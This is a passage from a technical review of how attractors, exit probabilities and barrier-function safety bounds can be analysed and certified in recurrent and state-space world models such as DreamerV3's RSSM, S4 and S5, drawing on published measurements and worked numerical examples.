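A state that crosses a basin boundary may return immediately. In *Escape from an attractor generated by recurrent exit*, Zonca and Holcman (2020) simulated a two-variable system with one attractor and one saddle. The state returned to the basin after 88% of outward crossings. If each crossing has a 12% chance of being the last, an escape takes about eight outward crossings on average. This average stayed about the same for noise amplitudes from 0.21 to 1.05. The state returns because the flow near the boundary is so weak that noise easily pushes it back.

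The mean time to the first crossing was 5.1 seconds, and each return trip took about 1 second, so the full escape took 2.6 times as long as the first crossing. In a model of bursting neurons, the ratio was 2.2. Factors of this size do not change the exponent in the exit time, but they do affect estimates of how long a memory lasts. If the unsafe states begin at the boundary, the first crossing is the relevant event, even if the state returns.

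### Learned noise in an RSSM

Freidlin–Wentzell theory describes the limit as noise shrinks to zero, but the noise in a trained RSSM has a size that is set by training and depends on the state. With Gaussian noise, the probability of a kick depends on its size relative to the local standard deviation, so the most likely escape path may run through states where the model's predictions are least certain. The noise also reaches the deterministic part of the state only through z, which rules out some paths. Actions also change the dynamics at every step. *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (2025) extends exit-time estimates to dynamics that change over time, but for continuous-time systems with weak Brownian noise.

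Categorical noise can move the state a long way in one step. Suppose one of DreamerV3's random variables has 32 categories, and drawing one of them would carry the state out of its basin. With the model's 1% uniform mixture, that category has a probability of at least 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, at every step. The state therefore has at least a 0.5% chance of leaving the basin over 16 steps and at least about a 27% chance over 1,000. Further training cannot lower these minimum probabilities unless it changes where the draw leads.

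The closest simulations to this case use small networks of random binary units. *Recurrence Resonance* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) studied five units that each strongly reinforce their own present value, so that all 32 combinations are nearly stable. Without added noise, the network visited only two of them in 10,000 steps. Under moderate noise, it visited all 32 and still stayed in each for a while. Under strong noise, it jumped almost at random, and the present state carried only 0.1 bits of information about the next one, compared with 4.5 bits under moderate noise. A chain with one state per attractor is therefore useful under moderate noise, but under strong noise, knowing the current attractor barely helps predict the next state.

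### Bounds on exit over a finite horizon

Even where the weak-noise theory applies, it gives only the exponent of the exit time, which is not enough to bound the probability of leaving within 16 steps. An analyst can prove such a bound with a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use these conditions:

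- B is never negative.
- B is at most η at every starting state.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is at most its present value plus β.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is then at most η + βN. This is because, if each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected final value of B is at most η + βN, and B is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe. If β is 0, B never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale, and the bound holds for all time. With unbounded noise, exit is usually certain in the long run, so a useful bound needs a finite horizon.

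For the one-unit network, take σ = 0.1, start at 0.9575 and call any state at or below 0.5 unsafe. The simplest barrier function is the squared distance from 0.9575, divided by 0.4575² so that it equals 1 at 0.5. The update brings every safe state closer to 0.9575, so only the noise can raise B on average, by σ²/0.4575² = 0.048 per step. Over 16 steps, the bound is a 76% chance of becoming unsafe, which is nearly useless. A steeper function,

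B(x) = exp(35[(x − 0.9575)² − 0.4575²]),

has η = 0.00066 and β = 0.00054, which proves that the chance is below 1%. The bound still grows at every step, and after about 1,800 steps it exceeds 100%.

Mazouz and colleagues applied the method to feedforward networks that predict a system's next state, with Gaussian noise added to each prediction. They divided the safe states into regions, bounded the network's output between two linear functions in each region, and searched for a polynomial B of degree 4. The table gives some of their results.

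| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions | Proved probability of staying safe | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 of 64 units | 120 | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 of 64 units | 1,920 | 0.492 | 6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 of 128 units | 3,840 | 0.599 | 225 |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 of 512 units | 1,728 | 0 | 171 |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 of 512 units | 288 | 0.088 | 26 |

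The probabilities appear to cover only one step. For the deeper pendulum network, for example, β is 0.458, so the bound for two steps would be below 0.09. The researchers also designed controllers that correct the predicted state in risky regions. These lowered β to 10⁻⁶ and raised nearly all the bounds to about 0.95 or more. At that β, even 1,000 steps would lower the bound by only 0.001, but the guarantee applies to the corrected system rather than the original network.

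In *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, Mathiesen and Calvert (2022) replace the polynomial with a neural network, which can represent a wider range of barrier functions. They train the network with the same kind of bounds they use to check it, and they split regions where the check is inconclusive.

An RSSM meets the basic requirement for these proofs because its next state depends only on its present state, the action and a random draw from a known distribution. The proofs can also handle large or categorical noise, because they use the actual expected value of B, but that value is hard to calculate. With 32 random variables of 32 categories each, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible draws at every step, so the analyst would need to bound the average without listing them. The bound would also have to hold at every safe state, and in hundreds of dimensions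 the method of Mazouz and colleagues would need far too many regions.

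## Exact analysis of linear recurrences in state-space models

Most of the difficulty in certifying a recurrent network comes from its nonlinear update. State-space layers have a linear update that an analyst can solve exactly, even in hundreds of dimensions, and several world models now use them in place of the RSSM's recurrent network. However, the exact solution requires inputs that do not depend on the layer's own output, so it does not apply to imagined rollouts.

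### Linear updates with nonlinear functions between layers

A structured state-space layer turns an input u into an output y through a state x:

x(t) = Ax(t−1) + Bu(t), with y(t) = Cx(t).

The best-known versions are S4, S5 and the linear recurrent unit, which differ mainly in the form of A. S4 uses a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction and runs a separate copy for each input channel. S5 and the linear recurrent unit use a diagonal A, so its diagonal entries are the eigenvalues. These are often complex, and then y is the real part of Cx. S4 and S5 learn continuous-time matrices and convert them to discrete ones for a given time step, so an analyst has to use the eigenvalues of the discrete matrix. For example, with a time step of 1, a continuous-time eigenvalue of −0.0513 becomes e^(−0.0513), or 0.95.

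The nonlinear functions are applied between the layers and carry no state across time steps. In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) pass each layer's output through an activation function, a gated transformation and a normalization before the next layer receives it.

Researchers adopted linear updates mainly for speed. One step has the form x → ax + b. Applying the step (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) is equivalent to applying the single step (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). A computer with enough processors can therefore combine steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,024 steps. This shortcut doesn't work if the update is nonlinear. Linear updates can also improve accuracy. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) reports that removing the nonlinearity from the recurrence raised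 test accuracy on most tasks in a standard long-sequence benchmark.

### What the matrices determine

Applying the update t times gives

x(t) = Aᵗx(0) + Aᵗ⁻¹Bu(1) + … + ABu(t−1) + Bu(t).

If every eigenvalue of A has absolute value below 1, the first term dies away, and the layer forgets its starting state at a rate that does not depend on the inputs. The other terms give the response to any input sequence. A single pulse of size 1 produces the outputs CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, and a longer input produces a sum of shifted and scaled copies of this response. Under a constant input u, the only fixed point is

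x* = (I − A)⁻¹Bu,

and every state converges to it.

In the scalar layer x(t) = 0.95x(t−1) + u(t), the state halves every ln 2/|ln 0.95| ≈ 13.5 steps when there is no input. Under a constant input u, it settles at u/(1 − 0.95) = 20u. Starting from 0 with u = 1, it reaches 10.2 after 14 steps and 18.0 after 45. If the input varies but stays between −1 and 1, a state that starts within ±1/(1 − 0.95) = ±20 stays in that interval for every such input sequence.

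In a diagonal layer, each coordinate shrinks separately at every step, so disturbances cannot grow before they decay, as they can with non-normal matrices. An analyst can also remove units with a proved error. If a unit has eigenvalue λ, input weight b and output weight c, removing it changes the output by at most

|bc|/(1 − |λ|)

times the largest input, provided the unit starts at zero. With λ = 0.95, bc = 0.001 and inputs of at most 1, the error never exceeds 0.02.

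Complex eigenvalues make a unit oscillate as it decays, and real eigenvalues reproduce this inefficiently. Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* that a real diagonal layer may need about t/9 units to imitate a single complex unit for t steps, or about 100 units for 900 steps. This holds if the complex unit oscillates fast enough and keeps at least half its amplitude over that time.

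Some of these guarantees extend to a stack of layers if every layer is stable and the functions between layers are continuous. Under a constant input, the first layer settles, so the input to the second layer settles too, and so on up the stack. The whole stack therefore has one fixed point per constant input, even though the functions between layers are nonlinear. Two copies of the stack that start in different states but receive the same bounded inputs also converge to the same trajectory, although the difference between them may grow at first as it passes from layer to layer.

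### Why a stable stack cannot latch a bit

A flip-flop needs two attractors under zero input, and a stable stack has only one. Setting an eigenvalue to exactly 1 stops the decay, but the layer then adds up the input pulses instead of replacing the old value with the new one. After pulses of +1, +1 and −1, the sum is +1, but the stored bit should be −1.

A nonlinear output function can compensate for a while. With an eigenvalue of 0.4 and pulses of +1 or −1, the latest pulse always outweighs all the earlier ones combined, because 0.4 + 0.4² + … is only about 0.67. The state therefore always has the same sign as the latest pulse. But 20 steps after a pulse, the state has shrunk to about 10⁻⁸, so a little noise can flip the answer. After roughly 100 steps, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the state to zero.

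*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) proves a much more general result of this kind, that one diagonal linear layer followed by a feedforward network can approximate any sufficiently regular map on finite-length sequences. This works because the state can retain enough information to reconstruct every past input. *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (2023) describes a drawback, which is that the memory of these models decays exponentially.

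### Selective transitions

Selective models, such as Mamba, let the input change the transition matrix:

x(t) = A(u(t))x(t−1) + B(u(t))u(t).

This makes switching easy. A scalar layer can multiply its old state by 0 when a pulse arrives and by 1 otherwise, then add the pulse. It then holds the latest pulse indefinitely. However, every state is a fixed point between pulses, so the two stored values are not attractors. A disturbance of 0.1 stays until the next pulse, whereas the one-unit network removes about five-sixths of a small disturbance at every step.

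Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) added a simple switch of this kind to S5 in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. A flag at the end of each episode makes the layer discard its old state, and the computer can still combine steps in pairs.

In a selective layer, the difference between two trajectories after t steps is the starting difference multiplied by A(u(t))…A(u(1)). The eigenvalues of the individual matrices no longer determine whether this product shrinks, since alternating between two stable matrices can make the difference grow. Mamba avoids this problem because its matrices are diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, but this form limits what it can track.

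The simplest example is parity, the task of tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A layer can do this by multiplying its state by −1 whenever a 1 arrives. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) proved that linear recurrent networks with finite precision and only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity for sequences of every length. According to *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), the task requires a state-transition matrix that depends on the input and has negative or complex eigenvalues.

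Non-diagonal matrices can do more. Grazzi and colleagues also proved that products of certain simple matrices, with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, are enough to learn any regular language, meaning any set of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognize. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that a single layer with input-dependent matrices learned to compose permutations. But permutation matrices preserve distances between states, so the layer does not shrink small errors, and they can add up at every step.

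*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) shows that a linear recurrent network can track the order of n items with n − 1 state variables if every rearrangement is known. Tracking is harder if the rearrangements are uncertain. A full list of the probabilities of all orders has n! entries, which for five items is 120 numbers instead of four.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) showed theoretically that nonlinear recurrent networks are more expressive than linear ones. The speed advantage of linear updates may also be shrinking. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes training nonlinear recurrent networks with 7 billion parameters in parallel by solving the equations for all time steps together. According to *M²RNN* (2026), however, this approach needs too much memory and computation to be practical at scale.

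### How much nonlinearity tasks need

In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe trained almost-linear networks with different numbers of nonlinear units.

| Task | No nonlinear units | Some nonlinear units |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | good accuracy | no significant gain, even with 100 |
| Repeating 8 symbols after 200 steps | above chance but inaccurate | often perfect with one |
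| Adding two marked numbers in a sequence | provably impossible | error lower by orders of magnitude with one |
| Applying a rule set by an earlier cue | chance | nearly perfect with one |
| 11 cognitive tasks in one network | 2 tasks solved | large gains on nearly all tasks with one |
| Turning commands into action sequences | 20–30% correct | over 99.9% correct with 32 in each of two networks |

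In the cognitive tasks, a linear network can learn to respond towards a stimulus or away from it, but it cannot switch between the two rules according to context. A single ReLU unit makes switching possible by giving each rule its own region of the state space. Brenner and Koppe found that the memory often remained a slow linear mode, while the nonlinear units acted as switches. Fully nonlinear networks did worst on the symbol task.

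These networks had linear output layers, so all nonlinear computation had to happen in the recurrence. State-space models have nonlinear functions between layers, so the failures in the table do not directly apply to them.

### Scores against RSSMs

*Facing Off World Model Backbones* (Deng, Park and Ahn, 2023) introduced S4WM, the first world model built on S4. Recall to Imagine, an agent by Samsami and colleagues, puts a variant of S4 into DreamerV3. *Hieros* (Mattes, Schlosser and Herbrich, 2023) combines S5 with a hierarchy of policies, and *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2025) uses S5 to train racing drones.

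| Study | Test | State-space model | RSSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | image error, four rooms, 500 imagined steps | 44.0 | 219.4 |
| Deng and colleagues | image error, seven keys, 654 imagined steps | 0.10 | 6.28 |
| Deng and colleagues | reward prediction, 201 imagined steps | 100% correct | 52.2% correct |
| Mattes and colleagues | Atari with 100,000 interactions, mean score (human = 100) | 120 | 112 |
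| Krinner and colleagues | real drone, full state observed | 4.87 s per lap | 4.92 s per lap |
| Krinner and colleagues | real drone, simulated camera images | 3.81 s per lap | 3.74 s per lap |

Deng and colleagues trained their models on recordings of a scripted policy. At test time, each model observed a full tour of an environment and then had to predict a second visit. In the keys task, it also had to track which keys the agent had picked up or used, so a fixed memory was not enough. The RSSM predicted rewards at about chance level. These environments were deterministic and visually simple, and the main tests did not involve learning a policy.

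Samsami and colleagues did train policies. In a task where the first observation determines the correct final action, DreamerV3 learned the task when the two were up to about 30 steps apart, and Recall to Imagine succeeded over much longer gaps. Recall to Imagine also beat DreamerV3 in the three larger sizes of Memory Maze, where an agent must remember the positions of objects in a 3D maze, and matched it in the smallest. The two performed similarly on standard Atari and control tasks, and Recall to Imagine ran up to nine times faster.

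*Perception into Imagination* (2026) gives newer scores for one of the larger mazes, 6.74 for Recall to Imagine after 3 million steps and 2.90 for DreamerV3 after 1 million. The unequal training makes this comparison unreliable. Comparing Recall to Imagine with and without a separately maintained memory is more informative. With the same visual front end, it scored 9.36 with the memory and 6.08 without it, so the recurrence apparently did not retain everything the agent needed.

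Hieros also differs from DreamerV3 in its policy, so the Atari comparison does not isolate the effect of the state-space layers. When Mattes and colleagues replaced Hieros's S5 model with an RSSM, performance fell in three of four games but rose slightly in Breakout. For the drones, the main benefit was training speed. The world model trained up to ten times faster and the whole system up to four times faster, while lap times were similar and neither model had any failures.

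These agents therefore seem to lose little performance with linear recurrence, and it helps on several memory tasks. If exact analysis were possible during imagination, it would not require a much worse world model.

### The closed loop in imagination

An RSSM's encoder uses the hidden state to produce z(t), so the state affects its own next input even when observations are available. The state-space models usually produce z(t) from the observation alone so that they can process all time steps in parallel. When such a model processes a recording, its inputs do not depend on its state, so the guarantees for stable stacks apply.

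In an imagined rollout, the predicted z(t) and the policy's action both depend on the layers' output and become the next inputs. The closed loop is nonlinear even though each layer's recurrence is linear.

Suppose that feedback supplies the scalar layer's input, u(t) = 0.1 tanh(x(t−1)), so that

x(t) = 0.95x(t−1) + 0.1 tanh(x(t−1)).

The layer's eigenvalue is still 0.95, but the loop has an unstable fixed point at 0 and two attractors at about ±1.915, so it can store a bit that would decay in the layer alone. If the feedback coefficient is 0.04 instead of 0.1, the only fixed point is 0. Further training of the policy could therefore create or remove attractors in imagination without changing any weight of the world model.

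Some guarantees survive:

- **Bounds on the state.** If inputs stay between −0.1 and 0.1, a state that starts between −2 and 2 stays there, whatever the feedback does. Discrete random variables and bounded actions give a world model's first layer bounded inputs, but Gaussian actions do so only if something clips them.
- **Bounds over a few steps.** Treat the feedback as an arbitrary input of at most 0.1 in size. A state that starts at 1.915 is then certain to stay positive for 13 steps. This covers the 10-step horizon that Krinner and colleagues used but not DreamerV3's 16 steps, even though the actual loop stays at 1.915 forever.
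- **Contraction under weak feedback.** If the slope of the feedback never exceeds L in size, the loop contracts whenever 0.95 + L is below 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, L would have to be below 0.001, so a layer with long memory tolerates very little feedback.

Convergence to one fixed point and forgetting of the starting state hold only under extra conditions, such as weak feedback. The error bound for removing a unit assumes that the full and reduced models receive the same inputs, but in imagination a small output error can change the next action. A tiny change in the state can also change which category the model randomly draws, so no slope bound covers individual draws. In Krinner and colleagues' model, a predicted end of the episode feeds back into the layer and can reset its state.

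State-space layers still make a proof easier, because the nonlinear parts of the loop are feedforward functions. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN could bound the outputs of these functions over a region of states, and an analyst could combine the bounds with the exact linear updates. No one seems to have published such a proof for a world model's imagined rollouts.

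## Measurements of attractors in recurrent world models

Researchers have barely begun to look for attractors in world models, and they must find one before anyone can certify it. *Biased Dreams*, the study that comes closest to finding one, reports that imagined rollouts converge on familiar states but does not locate any fixed points. Other researchers have measured Jacobians, Lyapunov exponents or fixed points in trained agents and in other kinds of world model.

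### Attraction in imagined rollouts

Berger and colleagues trained two kinds of RSSM on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move forwards. One kind had 200 deterministic state variables and 30 Gaussian random ones. The other replaced the Gaussian variables with 32 categorical ones, each with 32 categories. They trained each kind five times per task, for a million steps each time.

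To measure how familiar a state was, they trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and calculated how much the five predictions disagreed. For each trained model, they picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state, they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps, with the trained policy choosing the actions. They then replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the simulator's body positions with those an added decoder read from the model's state.

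In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states. The error against the simulator kept growing in rollouts from both kinds of state. The models also predicted systematically higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. When the models received observations at every step, their reward predictions were accurate and the error from unfamiliar states shrank.

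For comparison, Berger and colleagues tested an ensemble that predicts a cheetah's body state directly. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high, so disagreement was a useful warning. In the RSSM, however, disagreement could be low even when the rollout was inaccurate.

The evidence for attraction itself comes from plots. For the best of the five runs on each task, Berger and colleagues projected the model's states onto two principal components and drew the average one-step movement in each part of the plane. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main streams of movement in all four tasks and with both kinds of RSSM. The researchers call these results "observations rather than definitive findings" and leave a formal characterization to future work.

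They are right to be cautious. For the Gaussian model, the plots reduce 230 dimensions to two, so rollouts that meet in the plot may be far apart in the full state. Disagreement would probably fall somewhat even without an attractor, because states picked for extreme disagreement usually lead to less extreme ones. The policy also chose the actions, so it may have steered the rollouts towards familiar states. The researchers used rollouts with fixed action sequences only to find unfamiliar starting states, not to test for attraction. They also did not compute Jacobians. In the running tasks, any attractor is more likely to be a repeating gait than a fixed point.

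### Lyapunov exponents and Jacobians

The model's error against the simulator could grow even if its attractor were in the right place. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly small disturbances grow when a DreamerV3 policy controls the real simulator. Their measure was the largest Lyapunov exponent λ, the average exponential growth rate, which means a tiny disturbance grows by a factor of about e^(λt) in t steps. They trained three agents on each of seven tasks and ran each agent for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states.

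The average exponent was positive in every task, ranging from 0.015 for swinging up the pole to 0.169 for a standing walker, where a disturbance doubles about every four steps. With no controller, it was zero. The sum of all the exponents was negative, which Young and Pugeault interpret as a chaotic attractor, in which nearby trajectories separate but stay in a bounded region. For the running walker, a task Berger and colleagues also used, the exponent of 0.135 implies that a disturbance grows roughly 800-fold in 50 steps.

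Even a very accurate model's predictions would soon diverge from such a system. Part of the reward gap in *Biased Dreams* could have the same cause. The policy chooses actions based on imagined states, so when those actions are replayed in the simulator, they no longer suit its state once it has drifted from the imagined one.

Young and Pugeault also used the RSSM to make the policy steadier. They used it to generate three imagined futures from each state and penalized the policy for the variance between them. This lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks, though it stayed positive in six. All these exponents were measured on the simulator under the policy's control, and the exponents of the RSSM itself have not been measured.

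In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) studied the Jacobians of a different recurrent world model, which has a 192-dimensional deterministic state and predicts the motion of two discs in a box. They edited the state once to change a disc's velocity, using a correction confined to four directions, and ran the model for 12 steps with zero actions. After one step, less than 14% of the correction's squared length remained in the original four directions. They then multiplied those directions by the Jacobian at each step of the unedited run. The resulting directions contained 87–97% of the correction after one step and 88–98% after twelve.

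The corrections that the Jacobians predicted also worked. In nine trained models, restarting from them kept 74% to 103% of the original edit's benefit, and an LSTM gave similar results. A single linear map did much worse. When Chen and Liu used one derivative at the unedited state to predict the edit's effect on the next eight outputs, the median error was 19% to 116% of the true effect, depending on the model and on whether the edit changed a collision.

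A reduced model of this network would therefore need linear descriptions that change with the state, as Jacobian switching models have. A sound abstraction would need a small set of coordinates that can be updated without the full state, and Chen and Liu stress that they have not found one.

Jacobians can also show that a model does not contract everywhere. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) reports an average spectral radius of 1.285 for a learned latent model, and 1.018 after regularization, and notes that neither value certifies contraction. An average above 1 means that the spectral radius exceeds 1 at some states, so by these estimates neither model contracts everywhere in any fixed norm. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) bounds the expected divergence of a rollout using the initial error, the Jacobian norms and the horizon, and uses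 this bound to motivate a penalty on the Jacobian during training.

### Fixed points in trained agents

Agents without a separate world model are easier to analyse, but fixed-point methods have not suited some of them. In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) trained 14 recurrent networks of 64 tanh units to follow a smell to its source in shifting wind. They analysed the best five and found no fixed points. In four of the five, the network's state moved through a funnel-shaped region while the agent was tracking the smell, and followed an approximate cycle after the agent lost it.

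Brouwer's theorem nevertheless guarantees that these networks have at least one fixed point for every constant input. Those points may be unstable or far from the states the agent visits. In either case they would explain little about the agent's behaviour, which depends on changing inputs.

Singh and colleagues also computed Jacobians along six episodes, with the input set to zero. In one agent, the longest memory was about 56 steps and the next longest 13, though an episode could last 300 steps. Its most useful memories were also short. The agent's state was best explained by the smell's average strength over the last 8 steps and by how often the agent had encountered the smell over the last 46.

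Agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, are a more natural case for fixed points. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives such an agent extra steps to think before its first move, while the board stays the same. Its plan improves during these steps, and in one example six of them prevent a mistake that would have made the level unsolvable. The network's input is nearly constant during these steps, so one could ask whether the finished plan is a fixed point.

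Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained the plan in another way in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that particular channels of the hidden state store future moves. The connections between these channels extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and negative values at obstacles prune paths that don't work. This mechanism includes part of a learned transition model, although the agent was not explicitly trained to learn one.

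*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found competing attractors in a recurrent network trained to solve reasoning problems. In one example, a state that started near the correct attractor reached the right answer in one or two steps. A state that started near the false attractor, which is a real attractor of the network but gives the wrong answer, stayed there for many steps, sometimes forever.

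### Attractors that the environment lacks

A world model can have attractors that its environment lacks. Suppose a real pole's tilt x grows by 20% at every step, so x(t+1) = 1.2x(t), and a world model has learned x(t+1) = tanh(1.2x(t)). For tilts up to 0.2, the two differ by less than 0.005 per step, so the model would look accurate on data from that range. But the model has attractors at about ±0.659, and it maps the interval from −0.7 to 0.7 into itself. An analyst could correctly prove that the model's predicted tilt never leaves this interval, even though a real pole that starts at a tilt of 0.1 leaves it after 11 steps.

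The analyst could avoid this mistake by treating the difference between model and environment as a disturbance. At a tilt of 0.7 the difference is about 0.15, which is enough to push the state out of the interval, so the proof would correctly fail. In practice the environment's equations may be unknown. The analyst then has to estimate the difference from data, which are scarce in the dangerous states that a trained agent avoids.

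Tests of trained world models suggest that the difference can be large. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the world models of five trained agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. In the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21, the original DreamerV3 agent averaged −5.5 and the new policy −20.9. The new policy did worse than the original DreamerV3 agent in 23 of 26 Atari games. Each agent had only one training run, but the other models showed similar gaps.

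When an outside policy played Pong inside the DreamerV3 model, the ball sometimes disappeared. The property that the agent never misses the ball holds trivially in an imagined game without one. Lu and colleagues report that the agents' original policies produced visually consistent rollouts, so a certificate that covers a model only under its own policy could leave out the states where the model fails.

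They also found that DreamerV3's performance in Pong got worse when they froze the world model partway through training and kept training the policy. The agent seems to rely partly on continual correction of its model, whereas a certificate applies to one fixed set of weights.

In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) compared several world models on three control tasks. DreamerV3 earned high rewards, but its predictions one second ahead explained only 52% of the variance in the latent states that its encoder later produced. Separately trained DreamerV3 models also had quite different latent states, with an R² of 0.43 after the best linear alignment. The test data came from random actions, which may have disadvantaged DreamerV3, since it had learned from its own policy's behaviour. Schmidt and colleagues' own model explained 98% of the variance with a 32-dimensional latent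 state, but solved only two of the three tasks. A smaller and more faithful model would be a better candidate for certification.

Responses to disturbances can be wrong even when ordinary predictions are fairly good. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained 35 copies of TD-MPC2, a world model that does not reconstruct its observations, to predict a pendulum's motion. At 10 steps, the models in each of the seven training conditions beat, on average, a method that copies the most similar recorded transitions. At 25 steps, they were not reliably better than predicting no motion.

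The researchers then nudged the latent state and compared the predicted effect with the simulator's. The models' average relative errors were 1.3 to 1.6 at 10 steps and 1.7 to 2.3 at 25 steps, worse than the error of 1 that comes from predicting no effect. Some of this error may come from the linear map the researchers used to convert latent states to observations. Still, the result is a reason for caution in fixed-point analysis, because a Jacobian describes this kind of response.

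A model with accurate Jacobians can still have the wrong attractor. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) tests learned models of Lorenz 96, a standard chaotic system. Evaluating a model's Jacobians along the true trajectory instead of the model's own reduced the error in its Lyapunov exponents by 89% to nearly 100%, so much of the error came from the model visiting the wrong states. *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) warns that a model can track a trajectory well for a while and still have an attractor with entirely different geometry.

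Building stability into a model can make proofs easier without making the model more accurate. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) constrains the eigenvalues of its latent dynamics to stabilize its imagined rollouts, but a very stable model is wrong if the real system is unstable.

### A direct test on an RSSM

No one seems to have published a search for fixed points in a trained RSSM. The Gaussian models in *Biased Dreams* would be a good place to start, since their code is public and the networks are small. With a constant action a and the random part replaced by its mean z̄(h), the model becomes

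h(t+1) = f(h(t), z̄(h(t)), a).

This map has only 200 state variables, so proving that individual fixed points exist looks feasible. The test could go as follows.

1. Choose the cart-and-pole task, which has a single action dimension, and hold the force at zero.
2. Minimize q from many visited states and from random ones, to find fixed points and slow points.
3. Run the map forwards from the same states to find cycles and chaotic attractors. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025) does this for another learned model from 100 states. It merges attractors that nearly coincide and classifies the rest by their largest Lyapunov exponent and by whether they settle at a point.
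4. Compute the eigenvalues at each fixed point, and try to prove that the point exists with the Newton–Kantorovich test.
5. Put the noise back, and count how often the original RSSM stays near each attractor for 16 and for 50 steps.
6. Decode each attractor into a body state, set the simulator to that state, and apply the same force.
7. Repeat with other forces, following each fixed point as it moves, and finally with the policy choosing the force.

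A further experiment would separate attraction caused by the model from attraction caused by the policy by starting two rollouts in different states and giving them the same actions and random numbers. If their hidden states converge, the policy's reactions cannot be the reason.

Categorical models need more care because replacing a random sample with its mean or most likely value can make a temporary memory permanent. Consider a one-dimensional model with the update h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + 0.5z(t), where z is randomly +1 or −1 and has mean tanh(2h). Replacing z with its mean gives fixed points at 0 and ±0.9575, the same as in the one-unit network. Replacing z with its most likely value gives fixed points at ±1. Both versions can store a bit forever, but the original cannot. At h = 1, it has a 1.8% chance of drawing −1, which moves the state to 0, where +1 and −1 are equally likely to be drawn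 next.

Software can also return the wrong Jacobian. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes, Dreamer trains its categorical variables with straight-through gradients. The forward calculation uses the chosen category, but the gradient uses the derivative of the probabilities. In the example, differentiating through such code at h = 1 gives a slope of 0.571, whereas the map that uses the most likely value has a slope of 0.5. An analyst who uses that map should hold the categories fixed while differentiating, then check that they are still the most likely ones at the fixed point. If they are not, the point is virtual, like a candidate outside its region in a piecewise-linear network.

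Each simplification hides something.

| Simplification | What the test could miss |
|---|---|
| Constant action | attractors that depend on switching actions or on the policy |
| A few sampled actions | fixed points that appear or vanish between them |
| Mean in place of the random draw | behaviour that depends on which of several distinct outcomes occurs |
| Most likely value in place of the random draw | rare draws that carry the state into another basin |
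| A limited set of starting states | attractors that no search or run reaches |

The fixed points of the cart-and-pole task are also known. With no force on the cart, the real pole can rest upright or hanging down, wherever the cart is on its track, and the upright position is unstable. A faithful model should therefore have two lines of fixed or slow points, one for each position of the pole, and each point on the upright line should have a repelling direction. The task rewards an upright pole, and *Biased Dreams* found that imagined rollouts overestimate rewards, so the error to look for is that the model's upright states attract nearby states when no force is applied.
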